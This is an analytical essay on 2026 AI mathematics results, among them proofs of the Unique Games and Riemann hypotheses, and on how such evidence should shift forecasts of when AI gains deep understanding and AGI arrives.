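In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, a point away from the edge has four such partners. This gives about 2*n* pairs, since each pair involves two points. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, the partners are the points five grid spacings away, including those three across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far enough from the edge then has twelve partners, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Erdős got still more pairs by using numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. His conjectured upper bound is *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

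In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes the company as reporting an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement" over the best known. That means the number of pairs reaches *n* to the power 1 + δ for some fixed δ above zero. However small δ is, the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid once *n* is large enough.

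The model did this by using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, an approach Quanta Magazine (2026) called innovative. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, called the result a milestone. The article also quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who said it was the first result an AI had produced by itself that he found exciting for its own sake.

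The model applied known ideas where nobody had thought to apply them, which is close to the first of Benson-Tilsen's three abilities, but none of this points to a new concept. The result is better evidence of that ability than any coloured-grid puzzle, because nobody designed the problem to contain an analogy. The quick improvements also suggest that the model's idea was clear enough for other people to use.

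### A strange code

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, you give each variable one of *k* values, and every rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, a rule might require *y* to be three places further round a circle of *k* numbers than *x*. If all the rules can hold together, you can find a solution by choosing a value for one variable, following the rules from there, and starting again with another value if they clash. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to fail, it is NP-hard even to tell games where nearly all the rules can hold from games where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, such as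 splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones.

Researchers usually study such questions with a code, a long and redundant way of writing a value that lets a checker test it by reading only a few entries. In the "long code", the table for the value 3 lists the third digit of every possible string of *k* zeros and ones. To run a noise test, the checker picks a string at random, flips each digit with a small probability, and compares the table's entries for the two strings. If each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, the entries in a correct table differ 1 per cent of the time. In a table that lists the majority digit of each long string, they differ about 6 per cent of the time. The test therefore detects tables that mix many values.

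In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She texted him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code a crazy recursive construction and said it was neither the long code nor the later short code.

This result is the best candidate for a new concept among those discussed here, since the code allows a check that nobody could make before. But people already had the ideas of a code and a noise test, and the model found a new code of a familiar type. Benson-Tilsen's script for printing definitions also produces new things of a familiar type. People must then find out which of those are useful, whereas this code had to make a very difficult proof work. The code still seems less of a departure than his own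 example, a standard notion of curvature.

Moshkovitz was also writing on the evening of the release, when, according to Aaronson, humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI system's help. She also thought there might be a proof that used the half-space code, which she considers natural. If someone finds one, other researchers may never need the strange code. The strange code will look much more like Euler's graphs if researchers start using it on their own problems.

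### Waves and primes

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A circular ripple moving inwards becomes very tall for an instant at the centre, but it is spread out most of the time. The conjecture specifies how much better behaved a wave is on average over a stretch of time than at its worst moment. The day after finding the proof, the models translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI described the result that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

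The theorem implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room you need to turn a needle. Mathematicians had worked out these connections long before, so much of the theorem's importance comes from human concepts. The Lean check shows that the proof is correct, but not whether its central idea was new. The result is therefore not evidence for or against models forming new concepts until specialists have traced where that idea came from.

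Specialists have done this for a result about prime numbers from the same release as the Unique Games proof. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the relevant zeros of the zeta function (points where it equals zero) all lie on one line. This would imply that a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to *x* is wrong by only about √*x*. OpenAI proved the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that these zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error to about *x* to the power 7/8. For primes up to 10²⁴, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the full hypothesis allows an error of about 10¹² and the weaker one about 10²¹.

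Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". His assessment is the firmest of any of these results because he and other number theorists had worked through the argument.

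On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the problem with curves over finite number systems in place of the whole numbers. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by constructing a function that has many zeros at each of them. If a function can have at most *D* zeros, and it has *m* at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *D*/*m*. To say that a function has several zeros at the same point, you need something like a derivative, which has no obvious equivalent for whole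 numbers.

Alpöge had a simpler setting that combined two different ideas, one of them itself new, and he says he guided the work towards the right analogous situation. Drawing on these ideas, he and Claude tried replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* steps for a sum with *X* terms. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

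If this account is right, Alpöge and Claude took an argument from one domain, saw that an essential part of it had no counterpart in another, and worked out what could replace that part. They would then have reworked an idea as well as transferred it, though theta lifts themselves are not new. Alpöge presents the turn to theta lifts as joint work, so it is hard to tell how much Claude did by itself. The account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that made Claude, and nobody has yet published a readable version of the proof to check it against.

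In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares it to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person could. Zador warns readers that he is not a mathematician, and Alpöge's account does not sound much like brute force. Zador also recalls that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October Tao still thought the problem was beyond AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. He was badly wrong about the date, but the proof may turn out to contain the kind of connection he described.

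### What mathematicians make of it

Aaronson considers all this a transformation of mathematics, and he is especially struck by proofs that something is impossible. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a result about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps, and Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October, then proved in November that no method can go lower. Aaronson had never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than solving the most famous problem in his field, and he now foresees "a whole new continent of mathematical truth".

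A proof that no faster method exists is better evidence of new concepts than the number of results. A model can find a faster method by trying many candidates, but it can't rule out all faster methods that way. The proof has to identify an obstacle that every method meets. In Königsberg, for example, no walk could cross every bridge exactly once because each landmass had an odd number of bridges. The obstacle might still be one that mathematicians already knew from other work.

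Before any of these results, Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that models had not really solved problems that required creativity, and that they did not develop the philosophies and analogies that guide mathematicians through a subject. But he wasn't sure how fundamental the difference was. He described a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one, said that developing one might just mean putting a hundred different things together, and suspected that time was a large part of what models lacked. He also warned against judging a problem's difficulty after a model has solved it, since you can always look at the finished proof and decide that the problem wasn't so hard.

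His remark that models had not solved problems requiring creativity is out of date, as his reaction to the unit distance result suggests. His doubt about theory-building has held up better. The models solved problems in 2026 that Erdős, Khot and Riemann had already stated, but building a theory involves choosing which objects to study and which questions to ask about them.

Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, raised a different concern in a declaration on 11 September. They accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but called such solutions "only a tool and proxy" for mathematicians' real goal of understanding the ideas (quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, so people could treat the solution as a sign of one. A solution by AI may not be such a sign,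 much as a correct definition is a poor sign that a model can use a concept. The declaration also says that even a correct and novel idea from an AI system won't come alive unless mathematicians develop it and fit it into the rest of mathematics, according to a summary by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026).

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in a reply included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is harsher about sceptics in general, complaining of people who respond to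 every achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do that, and then name something else it can't do.

Asvin G. had imagined an AI system that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of Lean without introducing a single reusable idea, and asked whether that would be mathematics. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that the real proof is 60,000 pages long, according to Alpöge, who also bet that most of it was unnecessary. The length is therefore weak evidence about the proof's ideas, which could be few and good. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract them.

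The medallists and Aaronson disagree less about what models can do than about whether it is good for mathematics. A proof that people cannot follow may come from a system that understands it very well but explains it badly. The quasi-Riemann proof is more useful evidence because people have followed it. It shows a model using existing concepts with great skill, in a way that surprised experts. In 2023, a commenter suggested that using existing concepts skilfully would be enough to make AI extremely powerful. Benson-Tilsen replied that he did not think language models were skilled users of existing concepts, a view that is no longer tenable, at least in mathematics.

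### Would anyone adopt it?

Another commenter had turned Benson-Tilsen's view into a prediction that, in the next three years, language models would produce no novel and useful concept that an existing industry or research field widely adopted. The commenter's examples of wide adoption were use by more than 10 per cent of the people in the field, or a widely cited paper. Concepts about language itself did not count, because researchers might find those by examining a model's internals. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but said there might be some feeble cases in which a model had helped a person find a concept. He would become much more worried if a model made new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as fast, in a field that needed them.

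The three years ended in the summer of 2026. Of these results, only the unit distance counterexample appeared in time, and it used existing ideas in a new way. Even if many people cite it, it is a theorem, and the commenter asked for a concept. The code in the Unique Games proof came too late and has not had time to spread. On this evidence, no model passed the test, and Benson-Tilsen's prediction held.

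The prediction was not very risky, though. Galois died in 1832, and his work on equations did not appear in print until 1846, so the idea of a group would have failed a three-year test. Most good human concepts would fail it too, and a poor concept could pass if a large company gave it a catchy name and thousands of papers mentioned it.

A fairer test would compare definitions that models and people introduced in the same field in the same month, by counting how many later proofs depend on each. Lean makes this easier because a program can trace which definitions a proof uses. The count should exclude proofs by the model that introduced the definition, since that model might reuse it even where it doesn't help. Someone would also have to check a sample of the definitions by hand, because a definition can be convenient without being illuminating.

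### Research without a proof checker

In mathematics, a model can generate many bad ideas and let Lean reject the failed proofs. Most scientific work has no such filter, and the evidence there is much less favourable. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research on AI, and published the results in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

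How the models fell short matters more here than their averages. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. To form a new concept, a researcher has to notice that the old ones are inadequate, which someone satisfied with a first attempt will rarely do. However, this is the work of one organisation, Epoch AI, where a person can do excellent research without forming a new concept.

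Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement more directly in *TASTE*, published in August 2026. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. If each pair counts once, 60 per cent is about 55 pairs, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. The best of ten random guessers would do so about a third of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

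Models that can prove famous conjectures seem barely able to predict which research proposals experts will prefer. The experts could be wrong, since a proposal's value depends on results that nobody has yet, and people agreed with them only about three-quarters of the time. If models do lack this kind of judgement, they can still find a good concept when a proof depends on it, but they will have more trouble when they have only their own judgement to tell a good concept from a dull one.

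### Taking an idea away

It is hard to tell whether a concept is new to a model that has read almost everything. A test proposed by Benson-Tilsen would avoid this difficulty by removing angular momentum from the training text, while still covering momentum and rotation separately. The test is whether a model could then regain the concept from examples.

The commenter who expected a reasoning model to notice the quantity **r** × **p** also had a harder version of the test in mind. After the first problems, the model would get others that require summing the quantity over many objects or integrating it over a solid body, and a model that could solve these too would have more than a formula.

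Benson-Tilsen called his experiment underspecified because he was unsure whether to remove only the cross product or also every later idea whose definition relies on angular momentum. Kepler's law of equal areas shows why this is hard to decide. In a short time Δ*t*, a planet with velocity **v** moves a distance |**v**|Δ*t*, and the line **r** from the sun to the planet sweeps out a thin triangle with area ½|**r** × **v**|Δ*t*. The planet's angular momentum is its mass times |**r** × **v**|, so the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times exactly when the size of the angular momentum stays constant. Kepler published the law in 1609, long before anyone had the modern concept of angular momentum. If a tester leaves the law in, the text still contains much of the answer. But removing it, along with gyroscopes, spinning skaters and the structure of atoms, would take out so much physics that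 a failure might show only that the model knew too little.

A tester can avoid choosing what to leave out by training a model only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A team at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, on text with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, mainly so that scholars can explore what people of the time wrote and believed. Each model learned from 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Models of this size are good evidence that a clean cut-off is feasible, but if one failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about larger models.

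Success would also be hard to interpret. By 1911 Einstein had argued that a person falling freely feels no gravity, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces. A model that put these together would have made one of the greatest discoveries in physics by connecting existing ideas, as the quasi-Riemann proof did on a smaller scale. The tester, who knows the answer, might also give it away just by asking what gravity has to do with geometry. To prevent this, the tester could base the questions on problems that physicists in 1911 considered open, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

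The commenter who wanted a system to solve Olympiad problems from the axioms of set theory went further, ruling out training on any human text or on computer-generated examples that relied on human mathematical ideas beyond the axioms. The system could generate its own practice problems, and Benson-Tilsen was willing to allow other general tricks for deciding what to practise next. The commenter guessed that more than a fifth of the people on LessWrong who expected AGI within two or three years would have thought this possible in 2025 if the companies had tried. Those people might point out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned chess without studying any human games.

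But chess has a fixed set of moves and rules that determine who has won. The axioms of set theory imply endless true statements and don't indicate which are worth proving, so the system would have to develop its own taste. Exam questions would also be hard to pose. An Olympiad question about whole numbers and divisibility already uses both concepts, and it becomes a very long string of symbols in the language of bare set theory. If the examiners add definitions to shorten it, they give the system some of the human mathematics they meant to withhold. They could instead leave the questions unabbreviated, let the system introduce its own definitions, and compare those with ours.

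## How the evidence should change estimates of when deep understanding arrives

A system that worked out divisibility for itself from the axioms of set theory would persuade almost everyone that it had deep understanding. Most results are less clear-cut, such as a record score or a proof that combines known ideas in a surprising way. To decide how far a result should move her estimate, a forecaster has to compare how likely the result was if deep understanding is coming soon with how likely it was if deep understanding is not coming soon. If the result was about equally likely either way, she should hardly change her estimate, however impressive the result is.

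### Two results with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that current methods will produce deep understanding within ten years. (All the figures here are invented.) A model then gets a top score on a new benchmark. She thinks the chance of this was 90 per cent if current methods will succeed and 60 per cent if they won't, because models often pass benchmarks without deep understanding.

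In a hundred situations like hers, current methods would succeed in 20, and a model would get the top score in 18 of those. They would fail in the other 80, and a model would still get the top score in 48 of those. Current methods therefore succeed in 18 of the 66 situations with a top score, so her estimate should rise to about 27 per cent.

Now suppose she is waiting for models to produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians adopt. She gives this a 50 per cent chance if current methods will succeed and a 5 per cent chance if they won't. It would happen in 10 of the 20 situations where they succeed and 4 of the 80 where they fail, so seeing it should raise her estimate to 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 10 in 86, or about 12 per cent.

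Her estimate would have changed more if the model had done badly on the benchmark, falling to about 6 per cent. A test that is easy to pass for the wrong reasons can still be worth running, because a failure would change estimates a lot, even though the pass that nearly everyone expects changes them little.

The possible rise and fall must also balance, so that her estimate stays at 20 per cent on average. She gives the new concepts only a 14 per cent chance of appearing, so her estimate will probably fall a little but might rise a lot. If she would raise it for a success but not lower it for an absence, she has made a mistake. But an absence counts against current methods only once there has been time for a success, and mathematicians may need years to take up even a good concept.

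Ten results like the top score would raise her estimate from 20 per cent to about 94, but only if each were independent evidence. Benchmarks resemble one another, so whatever lets a model pass the first without understanding will probably let it pass the next few. Benson-Tilsen argues along these lines in his 2025 dialogue with Demski. As models do more of what people already know how to do, he doesn't count each success as further evidence that they will go beyond it, because explanations that the early models left open also predict those successes. He warns that his reasoning is probably flawed, but the arithmetic supports this part of it.

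### The missing update

The forecaster could also be wrong about how easily a system without understanding can do the task. When a model surprises her, she should revise her opinion of the task as well as of the model. Benson-Tilsen calls the revision about the task the "missing update". Another invented example shows how large it can be.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular model has deep understanding, and a 50 per cent chance that a certain task requires it. If the model understands, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If it doesn't, it has the same chance when the task can be done without understanding, and no chance otherwise. When the model passes, her estimate that it understands should rise from 20 to 33 per cent, and her estimate that the task can be done without understanding should rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

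If she had been certain that the task required understanding, the success would have raised her estimate from 20 to 100 per cent. If she decides afterwards that the task can't have required it, her estimate stays at 20. The missing update therefore makes a success weaker evidence, but worthless only to someone who was already sure that the task didn't need understanding.

The conclusion that a task needed less understanding than people supposed is sound when there is some reason for it besides the success itself. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but the programs that beat the best players were plainly searching through enormous numbers of moves. When number theorists read the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found a synthesis of known ideas, though they could have found a new idea. Someone who decides that a famous theorem needed little understanding should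 also predict, in advance, that models will prove similar theorems.

If a sceptic calls a task easy only because a model has done it, no success can raise the sceptic's estimate. By the rules of probability, no failure can lower it either, so the sceptic cannot cite models' failures as evidence. If models' trouble with an analogy counted against them in 2023, solving it in 2026 has to count at least a little in their favour.

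Demski accepts the missing update but doubts that it supports Benson-Tilsen's view. In 2016 he privately gave deep learning, the method behind today's models, a 50 per cent chance of being the right approach to AGI. He was still surprised when it produced programs that could hold a conversation, and more surprised that they had so little "actual understanding". Benson-Tilsen concludes from such surprises that conversation takes less intelligence than people thought, whereas Demski concludes that progress in AI takes fewer deep insights than he thought, since so much of it came from making models larger. He also thinks it possible that there is no missing update, and that current models are crude early versions, like the first aeroplanes.

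The surprise alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If models are like early aeroplanes, later versions of the same design should gradually gain the understanding that the first ones lacked. Benson-Tilsen expects the gap to remain until somebody has a substantially new idea about how to build models.

### What would move Benson-Tilsen

In a comment under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen doubted that models would soon come up with many interesting mathematical concepts, do insightful science on their own, or manage with 300 times less training data. He calls the amount of data "kind of a sideline", but seeing models create interesting concepts would "really shorten" his timelines. The concepts wouldn't have to be new. His example is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that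 no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Given any list, you build a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. A model that came up with this from scratch would impress him even though Cantor published it in 1891.

One commenter was surprised that neither man had mentioned AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the ones that help. AlphaEvolve had found ways to multiply certain tables of numbers with fewer multiplications, and had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its improvements had come from something other than what he calls algebraic work. The commenter didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen replied that in that case the results didn't seem very relevant.

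The commenter later asked Benson-Tilsen whether models' solutions to two problems posed by Paul Erdős, numbers 205 and 1051, had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate," he answered. He had not examined the solutions. He thinks "doing mathematical research" is a poor category, like "programming", which covers both adjusting a web page and inventing an algorithm. He said it would be surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts directly from models' reasoning and building further theory on them. But even that would not be "mindblowing" if some concepts of this kind can be found without much general intelligence.

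With that last remark, he applied the missing update in advance to the result he cares about most. Updating beforehand is better than updating afterwards, and the test can still be informative. If the forecaster in the first example raised her estimate of the chance of seeing the new concepts without deep understanding from 5 to 15 per cent, their appearance would still raise her probability of deep understanding from 20 per cent to about 45. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't say how large a discount he has in mind, and if it keeps growing, the test will become no more informative than a benchmark. His answer also covers only those two problems, so it doesn't show how he would interpret the unit distance result or November's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which are far more impressive.

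| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI within 10 to 15 years or so | 3–10% |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI in the 45 years or so after that | 40–45% |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2025 | AGI by the end of 2030 | about 0.5–1% |
| Demski | 2025, early in the dialogue | Rapidly self-improving AI by about 2030 | 50–60% |
| Demski | 2025, end of the dialogue | The same | about 30% |

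Demski lowered his estimate to 30 per cent without any new experimental result, after trying to write out step by step what would have to happen before 2030. AI companies seemed to find a major new training method only about once every two years. That left time for one or two more before AI research assistants had to take over much of the work, unless larger models alone were enough. He was no longer sure that this story was plausible. He also admits that his timelines depend on whom he has talked to recently. He expects superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but in less than ten years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines.

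Demski also said he would sharply lower his estimate for each year after 2030 if nothing "crazy" had happened by then. He would expect slower progress, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computing power at the current rate much beyond 2030. He would also take that absence as some evidence against deep learning as a route to superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen found the drop hard to understand, because Demski seemed to leave out the possibility that the methods of 2025 needed a moderate amount of further work.

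The two men's estimates would still differ widely even if they agreed about every new result. Evidence ten times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't would raise Demski's probability from 30 per cent to about 81, but Benson-Tilsen's from 1 per cent to only about 9. Benson-Tilsen would need evidence about 42 times as likely to reach 30 per cent. When Demski asked why he thought something big was still missing, Benson-Tilsen answered, "Fundamentally it's priors," meaning what he believed before looking at the evidence about current models. He argues that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, and that a computer doesn't contain those ideas by default any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. Demski replied that such a starting point makes almost everything in the modern world look improbable, including bridges, and that it needs a large adjustment because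 skilled people are trying hard to build the thing in question.

### What moved other forecasters in 2026

Early in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its writer's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. A footnote gives the new estimate as perhaps 26 per cent. Full automation here means that firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5 per cent. Moving from 15 to 26 per cent requires evidence that is about twice as likely if full automation is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't.

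Models had become surprisingly good at large software projects whose results a computer can check easily. With some human guidance at the start, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two projects. They can do this because they write their own tests and revise the program until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. The writer had expected that when checking was easy and no new ideas were needed, models could manage projects about four times as long as they could on a standard set of tasks. The actual ratio seemed to be about twenty.

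The same post describes a less impressive result that is better evidence about deep understanding. On a research task, the models had to improve something in AI that people had already optimised well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The writer thinks that models' judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. The forecast moved because of tasks that the post defines as not needing new ideas, so forecasts of deep understanding should move much less.

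Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, tested her own judgement more formally. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each harder one. Two AI models helped her judge the results, and she published the score as of 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

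| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes: not done |
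| Designing games | A two-hour visual novel: probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. By August, roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were done. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. But she didn't think she should mechanically raise her estimates for much larger events, such as the automation of AI research, because she had chosen these tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. This is a good use of the missing update, because it rests on how she picked the tasks and not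 on models' later success at them.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the year's evidence in July and reported that his AGI timelines had shortened by about a year (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Useful AI agents had arrived earlier than he expected, AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly, and Anthropic reported that its models were speeding up its research. The length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling every four months, but he had expected that, so it didn't change his estimate.

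The unit distance result didn't change Wiblin's mind either, although he called it impressive. He already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and the model had worked methodically through possible approaches until one succeeded. He said he would change his mind if models' reasoning began to show big flashes of insight, where a solver suddenly sees the whole problem differently. Developers don't directly train models to have such flashes, and even the best mathematicians rarely have them, so they would suggest that something new was developing. He is looking for a result that would be unlikely without deeper understanding. He also remarked that he had once thought a renaissance in AI mathematics might be near, but it hadn't happened yet. It happened within months, but the proofs of October and November would meet his test only if someone found such a flash in the reasoning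 behind them.

Only models' poor performance on messy practical work lengthened his timelines. In a simulation where a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best models had gone from making about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Another model, managing a real café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and had spent $16,000 of its $18,000 within two months. Cole Wyeth, the sceptic who commented on the 2025 dialogue, had cited a model's failure to run a vending machine as a main reason for doubt. He said that competent behaviour on such tasks would take his confidence in short timelines above 75 per cent. Running a café takes no new concepts, but it does require noticing what a fact implies, such as how the lack of a cooker affects what to order.

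Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has longer timelines than these forecasters. He told Wiblin (2026) in an interview, also recorded in July, that his median for transformative AI is 2038, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. Ord doesn't know whether getting there will take many small improvements, which current models may be able to make, or rare creative ideas, which he thinks they haven't shown they can produce. He also expects a delay of six months to twenty years, depending on the job, between building a very intelligent system and having it do senior work well, just as even the brightest graduate has to learn how a particular company works.

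Ord applies the same distinction to mathematics. He says that AI can prove statements within an existing theory but has not shown that it can create a new one. For example, before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. The proofs of October and November don't show this ability, because they settled problems that people had already stated. Still, Ord says that models may learn to create theories, and that he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

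| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | A leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Cotra | Roughly the same | Median early 2030 |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

None of these is an estimate of when deep understanding will arrive. Someone could accept all four and still think that models in 2030 won't be able to form an important new concept.

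### Whether powerful AI needs new concepts

In 2023 a commenter argued to Benson-Tilsen that skilful use of existing concepts would be enough to make AI extremely powerful, because important new concepts are rare and spread slowly. If an AI did need new concepts, the commenter added, it could test them in simulations, discard those that didn't fit reality, and retrain itself on the rest.

Computer security offers some support for the view that existing concepts are enough. Redwood Research found models "quite good" at breaking into systems without human help, partly because they know so much about the field. An attacker can succeed by using a known idea that the defenders have overlooked. Benson-Tilsen himself accepts that AI can be dangerous without being AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives the example of a fairly narrow system that searches for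 ways to build things atom by atom, which he considers a threat to humanity's existence. In 2025 he said that the kind of search that beat human chess players was already enough to be "very scary".

Demski's version of the argument is about AI research. He thinks researchers have long had more ideas than they could try. A professor might have a vision of how a mind works that several generations of students would need thirty years to build, and AI that writes software well could cut that time to a few weeks. People could then combine every good idea in the field and quickly see which combinations work. The AI wouldn't have to be creative, because people would supply the creativity and have far more time for it. If models reach that point, he gives people a 30 per cent chance of creating strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

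Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thinks it is unlikely to more than double the speed. He says most researchers never have the kind of idea he thinks is needed, and a lucky one has a single such idea in a lifetime. Having ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many such ideas. He also doubts that the AI companies are working on the right problems, and if they aren't, it matters little how fast they go.

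How much AI could speed up research depends largely on how researchers divide their time between having ideas and carrying them out. To use invented numbers again, if carrying out ideas takes 80 per cent of the time and AI made that part instantaneous, research would go five times as fast. If carrying them out takes only 40 per cent, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's limit.

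The evidence from 2026 gives Demski limited support. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records of improvements in algorithms, including chess programs, data compression and the training of small AI models. In August, none showed the clear acceleration that METR found in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws. One of the seven, the exponent for matrix multiplication, changed abruptly in October when OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, but that was a theoretical result and the other six concern working software. Wiblin reports a researcher's remark that some tasks that took a doctoral student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Progress had still stayed roughly constant, which suggests that computing power or ideas soon become the limit. But Redwood Research's writer believes that much of the current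 progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast engineers with ordinary judgement could do.

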